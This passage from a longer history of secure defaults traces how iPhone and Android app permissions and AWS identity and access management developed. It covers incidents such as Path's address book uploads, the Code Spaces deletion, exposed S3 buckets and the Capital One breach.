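| Secure default | Partial: app review at Facebook from 2014 and stricter checks at Google from 2017 |

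The specification came before the first major incident, whichever of the two dates is used. Facebook's partial default came at about the same time as Kogan's data collection, and Google's came after the worm. RFC 9700 doesn't supply a default for everyone else. It acknowledges that the new requirements may stop some existing systems from working together, and recommends only that people upgrade "as soon as feasible".

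## App permissions on the iPhone and Android

Apple and Google could make their rules compulsory, unlike the OAuth working group, because each company controlled a phone operating system and the main store for its apps.

Apple and Google both opened their app stores in 2008, and each had to decide what an outside developer's app could do on someone's phone. Even a solitaire game runs on a device that stores its owner's contacts, messages and photos and can usually determine the owner's location.

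### Review on the iPhone, a list on Android

Apple relied mainly on review. Its staff checked every app before it went into the App Store, and its guidelines required developers to get users' permission before transmitting data about them. The iPhone itself required permission for few things. Users saw a prompt, which they could refuse, before an app could get their location or send them notifications, but apps could read their address books without one.

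Google let developers publish apps without such a review and relied on permissions instead. They worked like this:

1. The developer listed the permissions an app needed in a file called the manifest. READ_CONTACTS, for example, let an app read the address book.
2. When a user picked the app in Google's store, she saw the list on the last page before installation.
3. She accepted the whole list or cancelled. She couldn't accept some permissions and refuse others.
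4. Whenever the app tried to use a protected feature, Android checked for the matching permission and blocked the attempt if the app didn't have it.

Android runs on Linux, which uses the Unix scheme of users and file permissions, and it gives each app its own user ID. On an ordinary Unix machine, the editor that Ted borrowed in Ritchie's example could read all of Ted's private files. An Android app starts with hardly any of its user's access and gets more only through permissions. Android refused access by default from launch, an approach Glaser had proposed in 1965.

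The Android Open Source Project's *App security* explains why Google asked for permissions before installation. At that point users are still comparing apps and haven't committed to one. Prompts during use would slow them down. Google also worried about prompt fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts press "OK" without reading them. It hoped that a single list shown once would get more attention. More sophisticated users could also spot an odd permission that others missed and point it out publicly in the store.

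### Path and the address book

In February 2012 Arun Thampi, a developer in Singapore, was thinking of building a Mac version of Path, a social network where people shared a journal with up to 150 friends. He used mitmproxy, a tool that displays the traffic between a phone and the internet, to learn how the iPhone app communicated with Path's servers. *Path uploads your entire iPhone address book to its servers* (Thampi, 2012) reports that the app sent Path his whole address book, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. He didn't remember agreeing to this, so he created a new account and tried again, and got the same result.

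Thampi published his finding on 8 February. He wrote that he wasn't accusing Path of anything nefarious, but that he felt "quite violated". Dave Morin, Path's chief executive, replied in the comments that the company used the contacts only to help people find their friends on Path. He added that Path had started asking permission on Android a few weeks earlier, and that an iPhone version that did the same was waiting for Apple's approval. According to AppleInsider's *Path apologizes, offers opt-out for address book uploading*, Path apologised on its blog the same day and promised to delete the data.

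Path didn't need the addresses in readable form. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that the company could have matched friends by comparing scrambled email addresses. This would have exposed much less than uploading everything did. Anyone could still have tested guesses against the scrambled versions, as the 1988 worm did with passwords, so EFF was too optimistic in thinking that nobody could recover the originals.

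Other apps did the same. Within a day of the news, researchers had evidence that Hipster, a photo-sharing service, was one of them, and it also apologised. Twitter acknowledged that it stored users' contacts and said it would tell them more clearly. The Next Web's *Congress sends letter to Apple questioning the Path debacle, developer data access* (2012) reports that Instagram quietly changed its app to ask permission first. The blogger Dustin Curtis wrote that developers had a "quiet understanding" that uploading address books was acceptable. Of the 15 developers of popular iPhone apps he had asked, 13 had databases with millions of contact records. His survey was informal, but the companies' own admissions support its result.

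On 15 February two Democrats in the US House of Representatives, Henry Waxman and G. K. Butterfield, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. They noted that Path had passed Apple's review even though it took people's address books without permission. Their last question was why Apple let iPhone users turn off location access for each app but not address book access. As members of the minority party, they had little power to compel an answer.

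Apple responded publicly the same day. Its spokesman Tom Neumayr said that apps that collected contact data without permission broke Apple's guidelines. He promised that a future release would require every app to get "explicit user approval" before reading contacts (Engadget, *iPhone address book issue prompts response from Apple*, 2012).

Apple formally replied on 2 March that the "vast majority" of the 550,000 apps from outside developers didn't collect or transmit any user data, according to Computerwoche's *Lawmakers want Apple to brief them on iOS app privacy*. Waxman and Butterfield wrote back that Apple hadn't answered all their questions, and asked about reports that apps could also access users' photos. They later sent questions to 33 other companies that made iPhone apps, including Facebook and Twitter.

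In June 2012 Apple showed developers iOS 6, the next version of the iPhone's operating system. *Apple requires user permission before apps can access personal data* (2012) reported that an app on iOS 6 had to get explicit permission before it could read the user's contacts, calendars, reminders or photos. Apple released iOS 6 to the public that September.

The FTC announced a settlement with Path on 1 February 2013. The "Add Friends" feature in Path's app had three options, one of which was to search the user's contacts. The FTC charged that the app uploaded the user's address book even if they hadn't picked that option, first when they opened the new version and again each time they signed back in. MediaPost's *Path Settles COPPA Charges For $800,000* (2013) gives the FTC's dates for the uploads as November 2011 to February 2012.

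Path agreed to set up a privacy program and have independent assessors check it every other year for 20 years. It also paid $800,000 to settle a separate charge that it had collected personal information from about 3,000 children under 13 without their parents' consent. Path paid no penalty for uploading adults' address books. The settlement came more than four months after the release of iOS 6, so it can't have caused the new prompts.

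### Did Path lead to the iOS 6 prompts?

The controversy over Path very probably led to the permission control for contacts. Neumayr was responding to the controversy when he promised a specific control, a week after Thampi's post. His published statement doesn't name Path, but it is hard to read it as being about anything else.

It is less clear who persuaded Apple. eWeek's *Apple Changing App Privacy Policy After Path Snafu* concluded that the company had "bowed to political pressure". But the letter and the promise came on the same day, after a week of bad publicity. Six days before the letter, the developer Marco Arment had called for the same change in *iOS address book should prompt users* (2012). He wanted iOS to prompt users for address book access as it did for location and notifications, however many apps that broke.

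Another developer, Michael Tsai, had complained about the same gap in 2010. He quoted that complaint in his 2012 response to Thampi, which borrowed the title *Path Uploads Your Entire iPhone Address Book to Its Servers*. Tsai had written that the iPhone made a fuss about location while "any random app" could upload his address book and photos. Apple already had the control for location, and at least one developer had publicly pointed out where it was missing, but the company did nothing visible about it for two years. Thampi's post fits Birkland's account of an event that speeds up a change people already wanted.

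Apple may also have been moving in this direction anyway. It began to require permission for contacts in a test version of its Mac operating system, Mountain Lion. If that work started before February 2012, the Path incident only brought it to the iPhone sooner. The prompts for calendars and photos are less closely connected to Path. Apple's original promise did not cover calendars or photos, and reporters had found since February that LinkedIn's app transmitted calendar entries and that apps could reach photos.

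Whether Path counts as a major incident is debatable. The app took data from many people, including contacts who had never heard of Path. The affair was embarrassing, but nobody documented any further misuse or financial loss.

The Path case also showed the limits of a written rule, since Apple's guidelines already prohibited what Path did and Apple still approved the app. A reviewer who opens an app and tries its buttons won't see what it sends in the background. Thampi noticed only because he was watching the network traffic.

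### Where the data went on Android

Android users could at least see that an app requested access to their contacts or location, but they couldn't see what the app did with that data.

Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) built TaintDroid, a modified version of Android that tracked what apps did with private data. When an app read private data, such as the phone's location, the system attached a label to it. The label stayed with the data when the app copied it, saved it in a file or passed it to another app. If labelled data left the phone over the network, the system recorded which app had sent it and where.

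Enck and colleagues surveyed 1,100 popular free apps and found 358 that requested internet access and access to location, the camera or the microphone. They picked 30 of these at random and tested them by hand in May 2010 for a little over 100 minutes in total. The system flagged 105 connections that carried private data. They judged 37 of these clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings. The other 68 came from 20 of the 30 apps.

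Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, sometimes when no advertisement was on the screen. Only two of them displayed a licence agreement, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. Seven apps sent out the phone's unique identifying number without telling the user. Two sent the phone number and codes from the SIM card, and one of these did so straight after installation, before anyone had opened it.

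The researchers chose their sample from apps that already asked for sensitive access, so two-thirds is not an estimate for the whole store. They also had to judge what was legitimate partly from server names. But a later version of *TaintDroid* reports that a similar fraction of the apps they tested in 2012 misused data in the same ways.

All of these apps had stayed within Android's permissions. Each user had accepted a list that included location and internet access, and Android couldn't let an app use the location for a weather forecast but stop it from sending the location to advertisers. Facebook had the same problem with the quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

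### Who read the list

Google's design also relied on people reading the list of permissions. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether they did. In September 2011 they advertised an online survey inside Android apps and got 308 usable responses. In October they interviewed 25 Android users in a coffee shop and watched them install apps on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves only as computer science students to avoid prompting anyone to think about security.

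In the main task, each participant had to find and install an app for shopping coupons. All the top-ranked apps asked for several permissions. The interviewers noted whether the participant looked at the list of permissions, and afterwards asked what had been on the page.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Looked at the permissions during an installation | 17% in both studies |
| Didn't know that the page listed permissions | 42% of interviewees |
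| Answered three questions about permissions correctly | 3% of survey respondents |
| Knew whether a familiar app could send text messages | 36% of interviewees |

The 3% figure slightly understates what people understood, because a respondent had to choose every right answer and no wrong ones. Of all answers, 53% included at least one right choice. The poor results on the text message question are harder to dismiss. Interviewees had just read the app's permissions aloud but did no better than if they had guessed. Of the four who had picked an app that could send texts, three said it couldn't.

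The wording caused some of this confusion. Android grouped permissions under large headings, and people read those instead of the details. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Nearly as many respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. People also couldn't tell what an app was unable to do, because they would have had to know all 134 permissions to notice a missing one. Even an interviewee with some Android programming experience got the text message question wrong.

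The researchers also made a mistake when they wrote a question about the camera permission. They assumed that it didn't cover the photo library, but later discovered that any Android app could view or edit the library without any permission.

Users had developed prompt fatigue despite Google's precautions. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings. Three interviewees volunteered that they had stopped reading the list of permissions. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

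Some evidence supported Google's hope that experts would protect everyone else. Five of the 25 interviewees knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and 22 read reviews before choosing an app, so a few careful people could in principle have warned the rest. But Android gave even experts no way to check what an app did with its permissions, which is why Enck and colleagues had to modify the operating system.

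Saltzer's worry about confused users on Multics also applied to Android. Android had permissions from the start, enforced them on every app, and refused access by default. The permissions still didn't help most people, who either didn't see the list or couldn't tell what they were agreeing to.

### App Ops comes and goes

Researchers had suggested letting users refuse permissions one at a time. Felt and colleagues advised against this until people understood permissions better, because it would add complexity without giving them real control.

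Google briefly offered this control anyway in Android 4.3, released in July 2013. A screen called App Ops let users stop an installed app from reading their location or contacts. Android's normal menus didn't lead to the screen. Threatpost's *Google Removes Privacy Regulation Feature from Android* reports that people reached it with a separate tool, the App Ops Launcher.

In December EFF published a post praising App Ops, and readers reported that Google had removed the feature that week in Android 4.4.2. Google told EFF that it had released App Ops by accident, that it was experimental, and that it could break some apps. EFF was suspicious of this explanation and argued that many of the broken apps would be easy to fix, for instance by giving them a fake location or an empty address book. Android 4.4.2 also fixed security bugs, so EFF advised users that they had to choose between those fixes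 and control over their apps.

Google's worry about broken apps was reasonable. AppFence, a research system that refused data to apps or gave them fake data, disrupted a third of the apps it was tested on. Developers had assumed that anyone who installed their apps had accepted every permission. This was a reason to introduce the change gradually, as EFF suggested, but it doesn't explain why Google removed the screen for people who had gone looking for it.

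### Prompts during use

Google announced a permanent version on 28 May 2015. In Android 6.0, users no longer had to accept a list of permissions when they installed an app. Apps asked for sensitive permissions when they needed them, and users could refuse and keep using the app. If an app asked again, users could tick a box to stop further requests. They could also withdraw a permission at any time in the phone's settings. Android granted less sensitive permissions automatically.

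The new system applied only to apps built for Android 6.0, on phones that ran it. Older apps kept the old install screen. This gave developers time to prepare their apps for users who refused a permission, which App Ops had not done.

*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar et al., 2015), published a month before the announcement, both supported the change and identified flaws in it. The researchers lent modified phones to 36 people for a week. The phones recorded every time an app used a permission and sometimes took a screenshot when the permission was sensitive. At the end of the week, each participant looked at some of the screenshots, learned what the app had been doing at that moment, and said whether they would have stopped it.

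The phones recorded 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Three-quarters came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and in most of those cases the screen was off. Android displayed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but the icon appeared for 0.04% of location requests because apps nearly always got the location by other means, such as nearby Wi-Fi networks or a stored earlier reading.

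Participants said they would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests they saw in screenshots, or 35%. Thirty of the 36 participants wanted to block at least one. Their most common reason was that the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. One participant, for example, didn't know why an alarm clock app needed their location.

The participants made these refusals hypothetically, a few days later, and wouldn't have to live with a broken app, so 35% may be too high. They were also a small group of volunteers, all customers of one phone company. But the counts of what the apps did don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they show why a phone can't ask about everything. Even if it asked only when an app was about to get location data, text messages or browsing history, or to send a text, each person would have seen 5,111 prompts a day, or one every 17 seconds.

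The iPhone avoided this by asking only the first time, and Android 6.0 worked in much the same way. Wijesekera and colleagues thought asking only once was a mistake, because on Android 6.0 a user's one answer covered situations she might see differently. She might reasonably let an app have her location while she looks for a restaurant, and then be surprised that the app keeps collecting it when the phone is in her pocket.

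### Why Google changed its mind

Google had argued for years that prompts during use would interrupt people and train them to press "OK". The documentation still contains this argument, a few paragraphs after its description of the runtime prompts.

Google's announcements mostly give commercial reasons for the change. Eason (2015), in *Android M Developer Preview & Tools*, wrote that Google was giving users control, and that prompts in context would get them "up and running" in an app faster. Lake (2015), in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*, told developers that people could install an app without first accepting a list of permissions. He also explained that under the old system, an update that needed another permission didn't install until the user accepted it. Neither named an incident, a study or a regulator.

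Competition from the iPhone is the most likely outside influence on Android's new permissions. OSNews' *Google unveils Android M* described them as essentially what the iPhone already had, and EFF had told Google in 2013 that Apple had fixed this problem years earlier. Apps on the iPhone could also keep working after a user refused a permission, which weakened Google's reason for dropping App Ops.

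Research probably influenced the details. Wijesekera and colleagues describe separate work in which Felt and others recommended that Android grant most permissions automatically and ask at runtime for about 16% of them. Android 6.0 later divided permissions in a similar way. But the studies of the install screen could just as well have led Google to rewrite its warnings, as Felt and colleagues proposed for the short term.

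There is less evidence that pressure from lawmakers led to the change. MacRumors' *Congress Weighs in on iOS Apps Collecting Address Book* reports that Google and Apple executives appeared at a Senate hearing on location data in 2011. That was four years before the change, and the Path letters of 2012 were mainly about the iPhone.

Android also had no single incident like Path's that forced Google to respond quickly. Felt and colleagues wrote in 2012 that Google's store contained apps that collected far too much data and others that ran up charges by sending text messages, and that malicious apps were becoming more common. These harms came from many apps over several years, so Google never faced the sudden pressure that Apple did in February 2012. This might explain why Google took three years longer, although the install screen may have mattered as much, because it let Google say that users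 had already agreed.

### Five dates for each phone

| Event | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2007; App Store in 2008 | 2008 |
| First mechanism | By 2010: prompts for location | 2008: permissions at installation |
| First major incident | February 2012, if Path counts | No single event stands out before 2015 |
| Shared specification | None; Apple sets its own rules | None across platforms; Google's model published in 2019 |
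| Secure default | September 2012: iOS 6 prompts for contacts and photos | 2008 in form; 2015 in a form that let users refuse |

Android introduced its permission mechanism and its default together in 2008, before any major incident. Its timing was the best of any platform covered so far, but the default let users refuse a permission only by giving up the app, and most users didn't know they were making a choice.

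Neither Apple nor Google needed a shared specification, because each controlled its own platform. Google didn't publish a formal account of its security model until 2019, when the first version of *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* appeared. Under this model, Android blocks an action unless everyone involved agrees to it, including the user, the developer and the platform. Google's developers had worked from this principle since Android's earliest versions, about eleven years before anyone formally wrote it down.

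### Prompts since 2015

Some researchers have tried to address the weakness of asking only once. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed software that learns a user's preferences and asks again only when the circumstances change. An app allowed to use her location while it is on the screen could do so again without a prompt, but would need new permission to use it in the background. iOS 8 (2014) already had a simpler control that let users allow location access only while they were using an app. Google added a similar option in Android 10 (2019).

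Users now see less about an app before they install it. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) points out that the details of an app's permissions are many clicks away from the install button, and that a collapsed menu hides the less sensitive ones. This spares people a list that few read, but it also makes permissions harder to check for the attentive minority that Google once counted on to warn everyone else.

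The prompts cover only the more sensitive permissions. An Android app needs access to both the user's location and the internet to send her location to an advertiser, but Android asks her only about location and grants internet access automatically.

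## Identity and access management in the cloud

Cloud providers had to write access rules for whole companies, not just for apps on one person's phone as Apple and Google had. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and storage over the internet, and Amazon dates its launch to 14 March 2006. Customers control what they rent by sending commands, each of which must carry a credential. In the early years, each account had what AWS later called "a single master key granting unconditional access" to everything in it. The key resembled the Unix superuser's account, but it covered every machine the customer rented, and anyone who held it could also run up charges on the customer's credit card.

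Files stored in S3, AWS's storage service, were a partial exception. S3 keeps files in containers called buckets, and both had access control lists from early on. A new bucket was private until its owner changed the settings. Customers could use the lists to share files with other AWS accounts, but not to give an employee or a program some of their own account's powers, so colleagues shared the master key.

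### Backups with the master key

AWS customers backed up a rented machine's disk by requesting a snapshot, which is a copy of the disk at one moment. Many wanted a program on the machine to request snapshots automatically. The program needed the account's keys, so customers had to store them on the machine. An intruder who copied the keys could delete every disk and backup in the account, or rent more machines at the owner's expense.

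In a wiki page, *Storage of AWS credentials on EC2 instances*, one customer rated the chance of a break-in as low but the potential damage as "enormous". They decided to start their backups from a computer elsewhere and accepted that a network fault might sometimes prevent a backup.

In *How to Keep Your AWS Credentials on an EC2 Instance Securely*, Swidler (2009) counted 324 ways to get encrypted keys onto a machine and store them there. None protected the keys from an intruder who gained superuser access to the machine. One reader suggested opening a second AWS account without a credit card, sharing the necessary files with it, and leaving only that account's keys on the machine. This worked for reading files, but snapshots still needed the master key.

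A better solution had already come up on an Ubuntu mailing list. In *Get AWS keys from within instance?* (2009), a user who said he was "still learning the ropes" argued that a machine should be able to prove its identity to AWS without keys supplied from outside, because a trusted account had started it. AWS introduced something very similar more than three years later.

### Users, groups and policies

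AWS replaced the single key in stages:

| Date | What AWS introduced |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2010 | Preview of IAM: separate users with limited permissions |
| May 2011 | General launch of IAM |
| August 2011 | Federation and temporary credentials |
| June 2012 | Roles for rented machines |
| Later in 2012 | Roles that users can take on, including across accounts |

In IAM, a user is an identity inside the account, with its own credentials. It can represent a person or a program. A group is a set of users who share permissions. A policy is a short document that allows or denies particular actions. AWS explained in *IAM*, its announcement of the general launch, that new users have no permissions until somebody grants them.

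A few hours after the preview appeared, Eric Hammond's Alestic article *Improving Security on EC2 With AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM)* showed how IAM solved the backup problem. He created a user called "snapshotter" that could only create snapshots, so an intruder who stole its keys couldn't delete anything or start new machines. The permission still covered every disk in the account.

smoser (2010), in *Playing with AWS Access Identity Management*, tried the preview three weeks later. He thought IAM was almost essential for people who shared an account, and found it "scary" to put an entire account's keys on a remote machine. But the first policy he wrote, for a group of administrators, allowed every action on every resource. IAM made least privilege possible, but customers still had to write the narrow policies themselves.

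### How to read a policy

Suppose Jane's company wants a program to store backups in a bucket called jane-backups, but doesn't want an intruder to be able to delete them. She could give the program's user this policy:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::jane-backups/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
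      "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::jane-backups/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

Its lines have the following meanings:

1. "Version" identifies the edition of the policy language. It isn't the date on which Jane wrote the policy.
2. "Statement" begins the list of rules.
3. The first rule has the effect "Allow". Its action, "s3:*", covers everything the storage service can do, because the asterisk matches anything.
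4. "Resource" limits the rule to files in jane-backups. The letters before the bucket's name are AWS's standard way of identifying a resource.
5. The second rule has the effect "Deny" and covers one action, deleting a file from the same bucket.

If the program tries to delete a backup, both rules match. AWS refuses the request because an explicit denial overrides any permission, whatever order the rules are in. AWS also refuses a request if no rule matches it.

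Jane's policy still lets the program overwrite an old backup with an empty file. Allowing only the actions the program needs would be safer than allowing everything and listing exceptions, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975.

Denials are more useful when a user gets permissions from several places. If one policy gives all administrators full access and another denies deletion, an administrator subject to both can't delete the backups. In IAM, a permission for Smith can't override a denial that applies to his group, whereas in Multics an entry for Smith could give him access that his project lacked.

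The rule can also lock people out. A customer could attach a bucket policy that denied access to everyone, including the administrators who would have to fix it. According to AWS, restoring access used to require the credentials of the root user, the account's original login, which has full access.

### Temporary credentials and roles

A user's keys work until somebody revokes them. In August 2011 AWS added temporary credentials, which initially lasted between 1 and 36 hours. They allowed federation, in which a company checked an employee's identity in its own staff directory and then requested a credential for her, so she didn't need a separate IAM user. Her credential couldn't have more permissions than the user that issued it, and the company could restrict them further.

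Roles extended this to machines. A role has permissions but no permanent keys, and a person or program has to take on the role to use those permissions. In *IAM roles for EC2 instances*, Samuelsson described how a customer creates a role, gives it a policy and starts a machine with it. Programs on the machine then get temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal service that gives a machine information about itself. AWS replaces these credentials several times a day. The backup program no longer needed a stored key, because the machine had its own identity. Developers now want to extend this idea to AI agents.

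Sumo Logic, a company that ran its software on AWS, noticed a weakness in roles on the day they came out. It had been giving each program its own IAM user and using ordinary file permissions to stop one program from reading another's keys. But the metadata service gave valid credentials to any user on the machine who sent it a simple request. The company suggested that AWS require a second credential, used only to obtain the first.

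### The reasons AWS gave

AWS didn't cite an incident for any of these changes. AWS (2010) introduced the preview by saying customers would no longer need to share passwords or access keys. In its August 2011 post, the company explained that its early customers were often individuals or startups, for whom one key was enough, and that larger organisations with more people and more to protect came later. Samuelsson's reasons for roles were also practical, since customers found it hard to distribute keys to large numbers of machines and replace them regularly.

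The policy language also seems to be older than IAM. A sample policy in the launch announcement has the version date 17 October 2008, almost two years before the preview. The public record fits the explanation that builders add controls because their customers need them, though some of the customers who asked for better controls may have had break-ins they didn't publicise.

### Code Spaces

Customers could still create permanent keys, and some published them by accident. In January 2014 AWS warned Securosis, a security research firm, that one of its keys was publicly visible on the code-sharing site GitHub. AWS believed someone had used it to start machines in the firm's account. That April, AWS stopped letting customers retrieve existing secret keys for the root user. In *Important Change*, Barr urged customers to create IAM users instead.

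Two months later, an intruder destroyed Code Spaces, a company that stored source code for software developers. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduced the company's closing notice. On 17 June someone flooded its servers with traffic and demanded a large fee to stop. The staff discovered the same person had access to their AWS control panel. They changed the passwords, but the intruder had already created extra logins and began deleting things. Within 12 hours most of the company's data, backups and machine configurations were partly or completely gone. Code Spaces couldn't afford the repairs and refunds, so it stopped trading.

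The intruder could delete machines from the control panel without logging in to them, which would have required private keys he lacked. His one login had too much access because it could delete both the data and the backups, including those that the company called "offsite". A separate account for the backups, with its own credentials, would have limited the loss.

Nobody has publicly established how the intruder got in. One of Dissent's readers guessed that Code Spaces hadn't used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity besides the password. AWS had offered MFA since 31 August 2009, but AWS's *Now Available* (2009) described it as optional. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Code Spaces Demise Exposes Cloud Security Failings*, Jeff Schilling of FireHost, a rival hosting company, argued that providers should turn security features on and let customers opt out. He had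 a commercial interest in criticising AWS, but AWS eventually adopted, for root users, a stricter version of his proposal.

At the time, AWS only gave advice. In a 2014 post, it recommended MFA and told customers how to limit their exposure to problems that had "recently been in the news". The post didn't name Code Spaces, and MFA remained optional.

### Open buckets

The next group of incidents involved S3, where storage buckets were private by default but many owners made them public. In 2013 the security company Rapid7 tested 12,328 buckets and found that 1,951, about one in six, were public. ITPro's *AWS S3 problems* reports that these buckets contained some 126 billion files. Anyone could list the files in a public bucket but couldn't always read them, because a file could have its own restrictions. Some of the buckets were meant to be public, since companies use S3 to publish websites.

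Four years later, the exposures became much more visible. On 12 June 2017, a researcher found records on 198 million American voters in a bucket belonging to the Republican data firm Deep Root Analytics. CNN's *Data of almost 200 million voters leaked online by GOP analytics firm* (2017) reports that they included names, birth dates and addresses. The bucket was secure two days later. Fortune (2018) reported that the consulting firm Accenture had also left more than 137 gigabytes of data open, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords. A security researcher found that data too, and neither report describes misuse by criminals.

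Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, measured how common open buckets were. They collected bucket names by guessing likely words and acronyms, searching popular websites and consulting internet address records. They then tested permissions without downloading private files. Of 240,461 buckets in June 2018, 11% let anyone list their contents and 2.3% let anyone add or replace files. Rapid7 had found that 16% could be listed, but it chose its sample differently, so the share may not have fallen. Writable buckets could harm people who had never used AWS. Earlier that year, someone had used one to make a Los Angeles Times website run code that mined cryptocurrency on visitors' computers.

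Buckets were private by default, but many people opened them, which Continella and colleagues attribute to a lack of knowledge or experience. Customers could grant access through an access control list or a policy, each with its own format. One of the lists' built-in groups, "AuthenticatedUsers", also sounded more restrictive than it was, because it included anyone with an AWS account, not just the customer's own staff.

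AWS responded in three steps. In November 2017 it put an orange label on public buckets, but that didn't stop the exposures, according to TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security*. In November 2018 it introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any access control list or policy that would make a bucket public. An administrator can apply it to a whole account, so one employee's mistake can't expose a bucket. In April 2023 AWS began turning this setting on and access control lists off for all new buckets.

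AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* says the feature guards against "a simple mistake or misunderstanding" but doesn't name Deep Root or any other case. Under a strict test that requires a named incident, the feature therefore doesn't count as a response to one. But AWS built three successive protections against a mistake that had led to a run of embarrassing news stories. The accumulated exposures, rather than any single one, very probably led AWS to build them.

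### Capital One

In July 2019 the bank Capital One announced that an intruder had taken data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. US prosecutors charged a former Amazon engineer, and a jury convicted her in 2022.

According to the prosecutors, she got through a misconfigured firewall on one of the bank's rented machines and obtained the credentials for the firewall's role. This made the machine a confused deputy, because the metadata service gave credentials to any program on the machine that requested them, and an outsider could make the firewall software send that request. The role also violated the principle of least privilege, since it could read large numbers of customer files, which a firewall has no obvious need to do.

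Swidler and Sumo Logic had both warned about parts of this. In 2009 Swidler wrote that an outsider might read a machine's internal data through a carelessly written web application. Less was at stake then because machines didn't yet get role credentials from the metadata service. In 2012 Sumo Logic pointed out that the service had begun to provide these credentials, which were much more valuable than the data it had provided before.

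Capital One's regulator fined the bank $80 million for two management failures, not assessing the risks properly before it moved important systems to the cloud and not fixing the problems quickly enough (OCC, 2020). Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020) dates the move to around 2015. The bank also spent more than $100 million on its response, according to ORX, an association that tracks losses at financial firms. This is the clearest major incident in the history of cloud permissions, because many people lost control of their data and the costs are public.

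In October 2019, US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the FTC to investigate whether Amazon had negligently left this weakness open. They pointed out that Google and Microsoft already protected their metadata services by requiring a special header on each request, which a tricked web application usually can't add.

AWS released a revised metadata service that November. A program must first get a session token, using a type of request that most tricked applications can't send, and then include the token when it requests credentials. This is close to what Sumo Logic had proposed, but it protects mainly against outsiders, because any program already running on the machine can still get a token. AWS said the change would help against misconfigured firewalls and tricked web applications. It didn't name Capital One, but its description closely matches the breach and came less than four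 months after the bank announced it, so the breach almost certainly affected at least the timing of the release.

### How long the defaults took

AWS offered each of these protections years before it made them standard:

| Control | First offered | Default or compulsory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA for root users | August 2009 | May 2024 for the first accounts; June 2025 for all types | Almost 15 to 16 years |
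| Block Public Access | November 2018 | April 2023, for new buckets | About 4½ years |
| Revised metadata service | November 2019 | Mid-2024, for newly released types of machine | About 4½ years |

Inconvenience partly explains the long wait for MFA. In 2009 an AWS customer had to buy a small device that displayed codes. Until November 2022, each user could register only one device, so losing it could lock a company out of its account. AWS began to give some American customers free security keys in 2021, and in June 2024 it added passkeys, which let people use a phone or laptop as the second proof of identity.

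AWS's *Secure by Design*, which announced the requirement in 2023, doesn't mention Code Spaces or any other incident. A later post gives reused passwords and changes in how people work as the reasons for it. Government pressure may have mattered more. CISA was promoting the phrase "secure by design" that year, and TechRadar's *AWS just hit a major cloud security milestone* links the requirement to AWS's voluntary commitments to the agency. AWS (2025) announced on 17 June 2025, exactly eleven years after the attack on Code Spaces, that the requirement covered every type of account.

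AWS recommends MFA for all users but requires it only for root users. That requirement might not have saved Code Spaces, which never said whether the intruder had used the root login. A company can still give an ordinary IAM user full control of the account and protect that user with only a password.

The other two defaults took longer because some customers' existing programs depended on public buckets or on the original metadata service, and a sudden change would have broken them. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) gave customers about four months to prepare for the new bucket settings, which did not apply to existing buckets. A bucket that somebody opened by mistake in 2016 therefore stays open until its owner notices. Google had a similar reason for applying Android's new prompts only to apps built for them.

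AWS has turned on Block Public Access by default since 2018 for buckets that people create through its website. The 2023 change extended this default to buckets that programs create, which mattered because large companies set up much of their storage automatically.

### Why clouds have no common permission language

Cloud providers could have used existing standards. In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "payroll clerk", and then assigns people to it. If someone changes jobs, the administrator changes that person's role instead of editing every file's permissions. Researchers at NIST described a general model of RBAC in 1992, and it became a US standard in 2004. XACML, which the standards group OASIS approved in 2003, is a language for writing access rules that different products can read. Rule writers can choose how to resolve conflicts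 between rules, and one option is the method AWS uses, in which a denial overrides a permission.

In its announcements of IAM, Amazon didn't mention XACML or explain why it wrote its own language. The most likely reason is that a shared syntax would have solved only a small part of the problem of moving policies between providers. XACML can express "allow this user to perform this action on this resource", but it doesn't supply a list of actions. The AWS permission to create a snapshot has no exact equivalent at a provider whose disks and backups work differently. A customer who moved from AWS to Google would have to rewrite her policies even if both companies used XACML.

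The providers also had little need to read each other's access rules. OAuth required a common standard because a photo site and a printing site had to exchange tokens, but AWS writes, stores and enforces its policies inside its own systems. When AWS did have to exchange messages with outside systems, it added support for SAML, an industry standard that lets a company's login system confirm employees' identities to another service. Common standards therefore developed for establishing who a user is, but not for deciding what that user may do. Incompatible policies may also suit providers because they make it harder for customers to leave, but Amazon didn't give this as a reason in its announcements of IAM.

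Google and Microsoft built similar controls but used the word "role" differently from AWS. At both companies, a role is a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns to somebody, as in the RBAC standard. An AWS role is an identity that a person or program temporarily takes on, so AWS's groups are closer to what the standard calls roles. Google's policies could originally only allow actions, and Google later added separate policies to deny them.

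Both companies also began with broad access. Google's earliest project-wide roles were owner, editor and viewer, and an editor could change almost everything in a project. Microsoft's early co-administrators had nearly complete control of a customer's subscription. Both tightened their login rules at about the same time as AWS. Microsoft began requiring MFA for its cloud's administration website in 2024, and Google said that year it would phase in a similar rule.

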